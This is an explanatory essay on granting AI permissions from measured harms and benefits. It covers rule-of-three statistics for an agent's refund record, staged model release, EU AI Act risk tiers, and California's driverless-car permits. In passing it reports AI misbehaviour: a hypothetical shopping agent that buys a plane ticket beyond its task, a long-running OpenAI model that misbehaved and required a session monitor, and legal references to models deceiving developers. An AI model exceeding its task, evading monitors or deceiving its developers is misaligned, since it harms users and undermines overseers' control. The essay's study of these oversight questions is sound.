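# Outcome-Based Access to AI Capabilities: Setting Permissions by Observed Harms and Benefits

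## How an outcome record becomes a permission

Outcome-based access means deciding what an AI system may do, or who may use it, based on the measured harms and benefits of its earlier use. Each decision changes an access grant, which is a permission that its giver can later widen, narrow or withdraw. For example, a regulator might open more roads to driverless cars after enough safe miles, or a software team might stop approving an AI agent's edits one by one because the earlier edits were sound. The term describes scattered practices rather than one established scheme.

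For example, an online shop might use an AI agent on its help desk. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks through software tools. One of this agent's tools refunds customers' cards, and the shop has to decide whether the agent may use it without staff approving each refund.

A company could set an agent's permissions by risk category. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A refund changes records and moves money, so it rates as high risk and a person has to approve it. This is a fixed tier, meaning a risk category that someone assigns in advance based on a system's purpose, capability or training compute, with duties attached.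 Tiers can rest on sensible distinctions. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's allowed autonomy depends on how much accountability its owner will accept and on whether its actions are reversible. A team can undo a coding agent's commit, but not a command that an agent has already carried out in a chemical plant. However, the tier doesn't account for how well this particular agent handles refunds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) does use incident history in its three-tier proposal, but mostly to adjust the conditions of access within a tier.

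The shop could instead test the agent before release on several hundred old claims whose right answers the staff already know. This at least measures the agent, but the old claims came from people dealing with human staff, and none of those people was trying to talk a machine into paying.

The remaining option is to start with limited permissions and keep an outcome record, meaning data on the harms and benefits that occur in use and the amount of use that produced them. A shop would probably combine all three options, using the tier to set the initial permissions and the record to adjust them. In its guide, OpenAI similarly calls for human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but it attaches no number to that confidence. Such a number can be calculated with old arithmetic from medicine.

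### The cycle

1. The shop gives the agent limited access, for instance to refunds that a person still approves, or to refunds under a small cap.
2. It counts exposure, the amount of use over which it will count outcomes. Here that is the number of refunds.
3. It records harms, such as money paid on false claims, and benefits, such as staff hours saved.
4. It divides each by the exposure to get a rate, and works out how far the true rate could lie from the observed one.
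5. It widens, holds, narrows or withdraws the grant, and goes on counting.

The company that deploys the agent usually runs this cycle, because it controls the approval step. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the loss, but the deployer could have done so most simply, by blocking any purchase without explicit approval.

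It is normal for a permission to stay unchanged. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents that run scientific computing jobs can freely read data and edit files in the user's own folders, but a person approves every job submission. Before letting the agents take a class of action unattended, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, the developers would want evidence that the agents do it reliably without human correction. They are logging failures and feedback to get that evidence.

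A count of harms is nearly useless without the number of cases in which harm could have occurred. Suppose one shop's agent has paid 12 false claims out of 60,000 refunds handled, and another's has paid 3 out of 300. The first agent has paid four times as many false claims, but its rate is 1 in 5,000, against 1 in 100 for the second. Hospital incident reports have the same limitation, since they count falls and bleeds but not the patients at risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance also warns drug companies against using the rate of spontaneous reports to say how common a side effect is. Some metrics for agents do account for the number of opportunities for harm. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, defines the policy violation rate as violations divided by the number of runs and treats severity of harm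 as a separate measure.

Runs may still be the wrong unit, because an agent that works for three days on one request has far more chances to go wrong than one that answers and stops. For the longer-running agent, hours or actions would be a fairer measure. A similar issue arises in drug safety, where *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains that a count per patient and a count per patient-year need different probability calculations.

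### What a clean record proves

A new record often contains no serious harm. Zero harms in ten refunds and zero in ten thousand both give a rate of zero, but the second is stronger evidence that harm is rare. Because a rare harm may not have occurred yet, the useful figure is the highest true rate at which a record with no harms would still be unsurprising.

Let p be the chance that any one use causes harm, and suppose that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses in a row all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

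(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The paper gave the rule as valid for more than 30 cases. By this rule, 300 refunds with no observed harm leave open a harm rate of up to 1%, and 3,000 leave open a rate of up to 0.1%.

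*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact version of the formula to agents that run commands on a user's machine. A common rule of thumb lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but that record cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. An operator who will tolerate a 5% failure rate needs 59 clean runs, and one who will tolerate 2% needs 149. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate. The chance that the eleventh run goes wrong is much lower, about 8.3% for someone who began with no view of the rate.

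### When to widen

A bound on harm settles nothing until someone sets it against a benefit. Let b be the benefit of each use under the wider grant and L the loss when a use goes wrong. Widening pays on average if b is greater than pL. Nobody knows p, so a cautious shop puts the upper bound in its place and widens when

b > (3/n) × L, or equivalently n > 3L/b

Suppose approving a refund costs the shop $2 in staff time, which it would save by dropping approval, and a bad refund costs $10,000. The agent then needs about 3 × 10,000 / 2 = 15,000 clean refunds before the shop widens its permission. At 100 refunds a day that takes five months, during which the shop spends 15,000 × $2 = $30,000 on approvals. At the threshold, the savings the shop has given up always equal three times the loss from one bad refund (n × b = 3L, where n is the number of clean refunds, b the saving on each, and L the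 loss).

Capping refunds at $100 lowers L to $100 and the requirement to 150 clean refunds, which takes a day and a half. This is the reason to start with a narrow permission. Small refunds don't automatically count towards a higher cap, though, because people who cheat have more reason to try when the amounts are larger. If the possible loss is in the billions, the formula requires more clean uses than anyone will reach, and the first failure would already be a disaster.

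An agent can still qualify after one harm, but it needs a longer record. After a single harm in n uses, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, which raises the shop's requirement from 15,000 refunds to roughly 23,700. Taneja and Weber use a stricter rule, under which any rejection by the human reviewer resets the count to zero. They calculate that if an agent has a true failure rate of 5%, reviewers should expect to give 392 approvals before they see 59 clean runs in a row. They consider this acceptable only for frequent, low-stakes actions.

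There is a reasonable case against using the bound. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that a decision should use everything known about p rather than a worst case, which often means using the average of p over its possible values. Even with a flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely beforehand, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n clean uses, and they consider a flat prior unrealistic. Using this average, the shop could drop approvals after about 5,000 refunds.

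They also show how caution can backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was taken to be 3/13,000, and 5.3% if their own average was used instead. The higher false-positive rate seemed the cautious choice, but it made the disorder look less likely. A seemingly cautious estimate can mislead an access decision in the same way whenever refusing access also hurts people.

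Still, the average depends heavily on the prior. In another of Winkler and colleagues' examples, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast dye and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, while a prior based on the old dye's known risk lowers that bound to 0.11%. The shop has no comparable earlier system on which to base a prior. It could use the error rate of its human staff, but the agent will not make the same mistakes as people. The rule of three therefore seems the better default for a new kind of system, as long as the shop knows that the extra 10,000 approvals cost it $20,000.

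### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula assumes independent uses, an unchanged system and a shop that sees every harm.

Refunds stop being independent when one customer finds wording that gets money out of the agent and posts it online. The shop then sees a hundred bad refunds in an afternoon after a long period without any. Because correlation between an agent's actions can only increase the evidence needed, Taneja and Weber treat their thresholds as minimums.

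The system changes whenever the supplier swaps in a new model, and the 15,000 refunds then came from an agent that the shop no longer runs. It also changes when the shop widens the agent's permission, which is less obvious and probably a worse problem, because the clean record built up while staff were approving refunds and widening removes the staff. Taneja and Weber point out that if the reviewers were stopping the bad cases, a clean run is evidence about the reviewers, and they know of no way to close that gap from the log alone. The shop can narrow it somewhat by counting each refund that a reviewer refuses as a precursor, an event short of harm that serves as earlier evidence of risk. It can also let a random sample of small refunds through unreviewed and audit them afterwards.

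A clean record can miss harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A shop may never find out that a customer lied about a parcel not arriving. If the shop detects only a fraction d of bad refunds, its clean record bounds d × p, and the requirement becomes n > 3L/(db). If it detects one bad refund in ten, the requirement rises from 15,000 to 150,000. Drug-safety analysts sometimes multiply their observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, but multiplying doesn't change a count of zero, so with a clean record the correction has to be applied to the bound.

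Even where all of this holds, the bound applies to the chance of a bad outcome on each use. If the true rate equals the bound after 15,000 clean refunds, the next 15,000 will include three bad ones on average.

### From staged release to iterative deployment

AI developers came to this approach through arguments about how to publish models. In 2019 OpenAI had a text generator, GPT-2, in four sizes, and feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the smallest in February and the largest nine months later. Between those releases, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gathered examples of good uses, such as code completion and grammar correction. It found some discussion of misuse but little evidence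 of actual misuse, and both this finding and the observed benefits counted in favour of releasing the two larger models. The paper also warns that states and other well-resourced groups are hard to monitor, so the absence of visible misuse was weaker evidence than it seemed.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this staged release and defines it by the time between stages, which developers spend on monitoring and research. It covers only half of the cycle, because OpenAI could slow down or stop but could not take back model files that people had already downloaded. A leak can also cut the stages short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leaked 12 days later.

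Setting permissions by outcomes also requires the power to narrow or withdraw access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. The developer can then vet users, monitor what they do, block those who break the rules and remove a capability that turns out to be unsafe. The paper's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an interface. It does not count GPT-2, because the smaller models were weaker at everything, harmful or not, and OpenAI had no control over them after release. OpenAI's starting rules for GPT-3 still sorted uses into rough tiers, with some allowed, some banned and the rest reviewed case by case. Experience shaped permissions only later, through monitoring and changes to the rules.

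Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing systems step by step and learning from each how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the company's handling of GPT-2, which it now presents as excessive caution by people who expected one sudden leap in AI. Miles Brundage, who co-authored the 2019 report on GPT-2 and has since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting that history, as Wccftech reported in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. The 2019 report supports his account, because it shows that OpenAI was already using what it learned from the smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones.

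OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the whole cycle taking place within the company. OpenAI first gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following several weeks. It did not report how many sessions or hours of use this covered, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

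## The EU AI Act: fixed risk tiers and how they can change

OpenAI could pause its long-running model and later restore access because one company controlled every step. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, relies mostly on rules set before a system is used. It classifies AI systems by purpose, assigns duties to each category, and requires developers to meet them before the first sale. Evidence from use can change a category later, but only through a few slow procedures.

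### Categories borrowed from product safety

The method comes from European product-safety law. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated toys, lifts and machinery by writing essential requirements for each class of product and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the requirements. For some riskier products, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark, and national market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and can order them off the market. A toy maker with twenty years of safe products goes through the same steps as a newcomer.

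The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the Act's lists, names four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Article 5 bans the unacceptable practices. One is emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which is allowed only for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems are legal but come with heavy duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices are, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The transparency tier mostly requires companies to tell people things, such as when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at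 a deepfake. Most AI falls outside these tiers and gets almost no new duties.

General-purpose models have no single intended use, so they fit this scheme badly and the Act gives them separate rules. Their developers generally have to document them. Extra duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore crosses the line after about 4.2 trillion tokens:

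6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

A developer can make this calculation before training starts, without waiting for a test result or an injury. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Toh and Jain point out that the relationship changes as training methods improve, and they would let compute set a model's minimum tier but never its maximum. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

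### One hiring tool, classified

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the best fifty. The company first checks the prohibited list. Scoring applications isn't on it, though a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews probably would be. The software isn't part of a regulated product, so Annex I doesn't apply. Annex III does apply, because its employment entry covers tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates.

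Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only converted CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but its provider would still have to register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop that duty and the legislators refused, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cooley. The scoring tool can't qualify, because the Act denies the exemption to any system that profiles people.

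The company's CV tool would probably still be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), even if a recruiter made the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, whoever makes the decision. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* goes further, interpreting the draft to mean that human involvement has no effect on classification, because a human reviewer doesn't change what the tool is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. This duty applies to the CV tool whatever its record, whereas the online shop could drop its staff approvals once the refund agent had a long enough record.

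So the tool is high-risk. The company has to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, write technical documentation, design the tool for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Once official standards exist, the company can follow them to gain a presumption of compliance, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The company then assesses its own compliance. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The company has the same duties whether its tool has five years of demonstrably fair results or was finished last week, although an older tool gives it better data for the risk assessment.

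### Where outcomes enter

Once a high-risk system is on sale, its provider must collect safety data on it in use, which is called post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires a plan for gathering and analysing performance data over the system's whole life, partly from the organisations that use it. This is the most likely place in the Act to find an outcome record that includes exposure, because employers know how many applications the CV tool has scored. The Commission was originally going to impose one template for these plans, but in 2026 the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Companies may then count different things, which would make their rates hard to compare.

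Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These are deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlawful discrimination by the CV tool would count as a breach of rights, but the provider could report it only if somebody noticed it.

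A national authority can also act against one system without changing any tier. Under Article 79, it evaluates a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. These powers are the closest the Act comes to outcome-based access, because they let an authority narrow or end a system's access to the market on evidence of harm. They don't let it lighten the system's duties on evidence of safety.

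The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lets the Commission move a use into the high-risk tier by adding it to Annex III through a delegated act. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed there. The Commission must judge that risk against eleven criteria. These include how far the system has already caused harm or serious concern about harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities, and the size and likelihood of its benefits to individuals, groups or society. They also include how widely people use the system, whether those affected can opt out, and whether the results are easy to reverse. The Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse.

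Article 7 does not weight these criteria, so it is unclear how much benefit would offset a given harm. Taking a use off the list is also harder than keeping one off, because the use must no longer pose any significant risk and the deletion must not lower the overall level of protection. A use of moderate risk therefore tends to keep its current status. If ten years of data showed that CV tools discriminate less than human recruiters do, that would be strong evidence of a benefit. But the tools would still reject some people unfairly, and the Commission could delete the entry only if it judged that remaining risk insignificant.

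The EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess Annex III and the prohibited list every year. A wider review, due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, covers the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission can't change a prohibition or add an area by itself, because that takes new legislation.

### What has changed so far

The EU has not yet moved any use into or out of Annex III on evidence of outcomes. It arguably can't yet, because Article 7 is one of the high-risk provisions, which the Digital Omnibus has postponed to 2 December 2027. Under another article, however, the Commission's delegated power began in August 2024.

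The EU has extended the prohibited list once, partly because of harm in use. For its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law, such as privacy and copyright disputes. About a tenth involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission looked more closely at roughly 30%, or some 1,100 incidents, two-thirds of them because they might concern practices worth prohibiting. Sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, stood out among these, and the Commission recorded a potential gap. The existing bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities didn't cover such deepfakes, since the software doesn't manipulate its victims into doing anything.

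The Digital Omnibus closed it in July. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union justifies the change by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems and the lasting psychological harm they can do, but it gives no incident numbers or rate. Evidence of harm therefore helped to change a tier. The change is weaker evidence that the yearly review works, because negotiations on the Omnibus were already under way when the Commission submitted its report.

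Under one part of the new ban, whether a product is legal can depend on how its provider responds to misuse. A general image generator may be able to produce such images even if that is not its purpose. If the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design, the provider may sell it only with reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

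The review left Annex III unchanged. Many member states told the Commission that changes would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. The incidents included many political disinformation campaigns, which fall within a listed area but not clearly within a listed use, and the Commission marked these for further monitoring. It decided against listing cameras that detect traffic offences, reasoning that administrative offences have milder consequences than crimes. The Commission did not weigh benefits in any of its assessments, although Article 7 requires it to consider them.

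For AI systems that people use to teach themselves, the Commission noted that evidence of high risk was limited and that no incident had been identified. But it gave no figure for how much people use these systems, so the absence of identified incidents doesn't put an upper limit on the rate of harm. Newspapers also rarely report that a tutoring program taught someone badly, so such incidents may go unidentified.

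The EU also changed the high-risk tier in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any record of harm. It narrowed "safety component" to exclude features that only assist users or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It moved machinery from the Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law to avoid overlapping rules. It also postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from Cooley and the text of the Omnibus.

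| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
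| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The CV tool's maker therefore has no high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, and perhaps none afterwards. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Still, the rule gives companies some reason to launch early and then leave the design alone.

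### What an incident count can say

Post-market monitoring and Article 73 reports apply to high-risk systems, so for most Annex III uses they are also delayed. Until they start, the public record is mostly press coverage.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI to find incidents in public sources, mostly news stories. It recorded 3,791 incidents in 17 months, or about 223 a month. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors review submitted reports, added about that many in a year. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The monitor and the database cover the same world, so most of the gap must come from how each one finds and defines an incident.

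The 56% rise is just as hard to interpret. More people were using AI in 2024 and more journalists were writing about it, and either could raise the count even if the systems were no more dangerous. If use doubled over that year, a 56% rise in incidents would mean the rate per use fell by 22%.

The European Commission acknowledges most of these limits. Incident databases are incomplete and contain unverified reports, many of the events happened outside Europe, and the summaries are often too short to classify. It therefore reported many results in phrases such as "substantial part" instead of percentages.

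Under-reporting is worse for some harms than for others. A self-driving car crashes in public, whereas a rejected job applicant gets a short email and cannot see how the software scored anyone else. CV scanning appears among the Commission's incidents, but probably only a small share of the cases do. Suppose the CV tool handles 200,000 applications a year, 40,000 of them from ethnic minorities, and rejects those applicants five percentage points more often than equally qualified others. That makes 2,000 unfair rejections a year, and quite possibly none of them would be recorded in any database.

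The pattern appears only when someone compares groups, which requires data on ethnicity. The European Union now allows employers who use high-risk tools to process such sensitive data to look for bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It does not require them to look, so an employer who never makes the comparison will have no record of bias, even if the tool is biased.

Mandatory reporting removes the dependence on journalists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers only stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives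 its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, so the CV tool's 2,000 rejections would not qualify. The state keeps individual reports confidential and does not have to produce an anonymised summary until January 2027, so SB 53 has produced no public count yet.

Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires companies to publish how much people use their systems, so even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate. A company that searches its logs carefully will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator that rewarded low counts would favor careless companies.

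### The case for fixed tiers, and the replies

With records this poor, it is reasonable to set duties in advance. There are also arguments for fixed tiers that would survive better data.

One argument for fixed tiers is predictability. A developer can read Annex III before writing any code and find out what the law will require, whereas under an outcome-based rule the duties depend on results not yet known. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) adds that tiers force developers to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and let the public see how much risk it is being asked to bear. The predictability argument is weaker because the EU published the postponement of the Annex III duties on 24 July 2026, nine days before they were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time may well have gained nothing over those that had waited.

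Fixed tiers can also protect people before anyone is hurt, whereas an outcome record exists only after a tool has been used. By the rule of three, the CV tool's maker would need about 3,000 applicants, none of them harmed, to show with 95% confidence that the tool harms fewer than one in a thousand. If the tool is harmful, some applicants will be hurt before the record shows it, even though they never agreed to take part and the time saved goes to the employer.

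Advance duties shift some of that burden to the company. But a check before sale only catches problems that the assessor thinks of, and the company that wants to sell the CV tool assesses it itself. The list of prohibited practices also did not protect the first victims of sexual deepfakes, because legislators added the deepfake ban only after the software was in wide use.

The argument from rights is probably the strongest, because better measurement would not weaken it. The refund shop could compare the average benefit of each use with the expected loss because it received the benefit and bore the loss. An applicant whom the tool rejects because of her ethnicity gains nothing from the time the recruiter saves, and no amount of saved time makes the rejection lawful. Adding up benefits and losses across everyone would hide both facts. Regulators could apply the same duty not to discriminate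 to every tool and still use the tools' recorded results to decide which to inspect first. They should also consider that without the tool, the decision is left to human recruiters, who keep no logs and may be more biased.

Another problem with fixed lists is that regulators sometimes can't add a use even when there is evidence that it causes harm. Before the Act passed, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) objected that the Commission could add new uses only within areas that legislators had already identified. Self-help therapy chatbots now seem to be an example. A member state and several other respondents told the Commission that these chatbots might damage users' mental health. Some count as medical devices, and others may fall under the rules on emotion recognition or the ban on manipulation. Most of the rest match no listed use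 and don't obviously belong to any of the eight areas. If they fall outside those areas, the Commission could not add them by delegated act, however much harm anyone documented.

A tier also has to specify what the developer should do, and experts don't agree on that for general-purpose systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate such systems and address AI built for narrow tasks. They find no stable scientific consensus to replace those standards. A fixed list of duties for general-purpose systems could soon be out of date.

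Caputo and colleagues, in a memo that came out of an expert meeting at Oxford, propose keeping the tiers but reassigning systems repeatedly. The proposal covers advanced general-purpose AI, where developers already set their own capability thresholds. A developer would place a model in a provisional tier before training, based on planned compute, data and design, then test it during and after training. After release, the developer would reassess the model whenever something important changed, such as when someone found a new way around the safeguards or a skilled attacker appeared. If the model moved up a tier, the developer would have to add protections until it came back down. If no protection was enough, the developer should not deploy it.

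Ideally each tier would correspond to an amount of expected harm. In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Annex III has no such figure for CV screening or any other use. The proposal also includes safety margins, which would be wider in the higher tiers and where measurement is less certain.

Most of the evidence for these decisions would come from tests and risk models, and a smaller part from records of use. Caputo and colleagues expect these records to help most in cybersecurity, where small attacks on weak systems are likely to precede large attacks on strong ones, and existing reporting systems catch many of these precursors. They see no comparable way to estimate the severity of losing control over an AI system, and would rely on scenarios instead.

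They also want benefits to count, because people lose out when a safe and useful system is withheld from them. But they would focus on harm until researchers can measure benefits better. Nobody can predict how much one model will contribute to curing cancer, and there is no agreed way to weigh economic growth against deaths in a terrorist attack.

This caution is understandable, but leaving benefits out values them at zero, and a rough estimate would usually be more accurate. For narrower systems, by contrast, benefits can be easier to measure than harms. An employer can count the hours that a CV tool saves in its first week, but needs months of decisions to detect bias. A regulator that counted whatever it could measure first would see the benefits long before the harm and widen access too early.

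## Driverless cars in California: permits that follow the driving record

Driverless cars produce a better outcome record than hiring software does. Their crashes happen on public streets, federal rules require operators to report them, and each company knows how many miles its cars have driven. California uses this record to set permissions. It issues permits in stages, can limit them to certain roads or areas, and has taken access away from two large operators: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026.

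### The permit stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants three kinds of permit. A company starts with permission to test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel. It can then apply to test them with nobody at the wheel, and after that to deploy them, which means running them outside a test programme. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services.

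The two agencies check different things. In late 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, could operate, but CBS News reported that service in San Diego still needed the CPUC's approval. The CPUC (2026) reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan, including how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars.

Few companies reach the last stage. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver. Six have received a permit to test without a driver, and three have received one to deploy driverless cars.

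California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before moving to the next. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. According to California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a company applying to deploy driverless cars must report its test miles in the conditions where it wants to operate, along with the past year's collisions, hard-braking events and cases of a car becoming immobilised. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, and the rules don't require it to weigh that risk against any benefit.

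Driving 50,000 miles is a weak test of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it has them no more often than people do. The minimum mileage therefore screens out only bad systems, and regulators have to rely mostly on the safety case.

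### What the 2026 rules changed

The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. They change what companies report and what the DMV can do in response. They do not change the CPUC's separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The older reports centred on disengagements, when a test driver took over or the software handed back control. A company could lower that count by telling its drivers to step in less. The new reports cover system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, which are all precursors, and expand collision reporting. Companies must also report miles travelled, so the DMV can calculate rates, which regulators can't do with the EU's incident reports. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

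The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it. It can cut the number of cars in an area, bar them from particular areas or types of road, limit driving by speed, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

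To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules don't specify a sufficient mileage or failure rate, so officials have wide discretion and the company can't be sure how much evidence it needs.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its driverless permits after one crash. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. The order says the car then tried to pull over, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph with the pedestrian still underneath.

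Cruise met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

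The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) extended the suspension to driverless testing and set no end date. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. In effect, this returned Cruise to the first stage.

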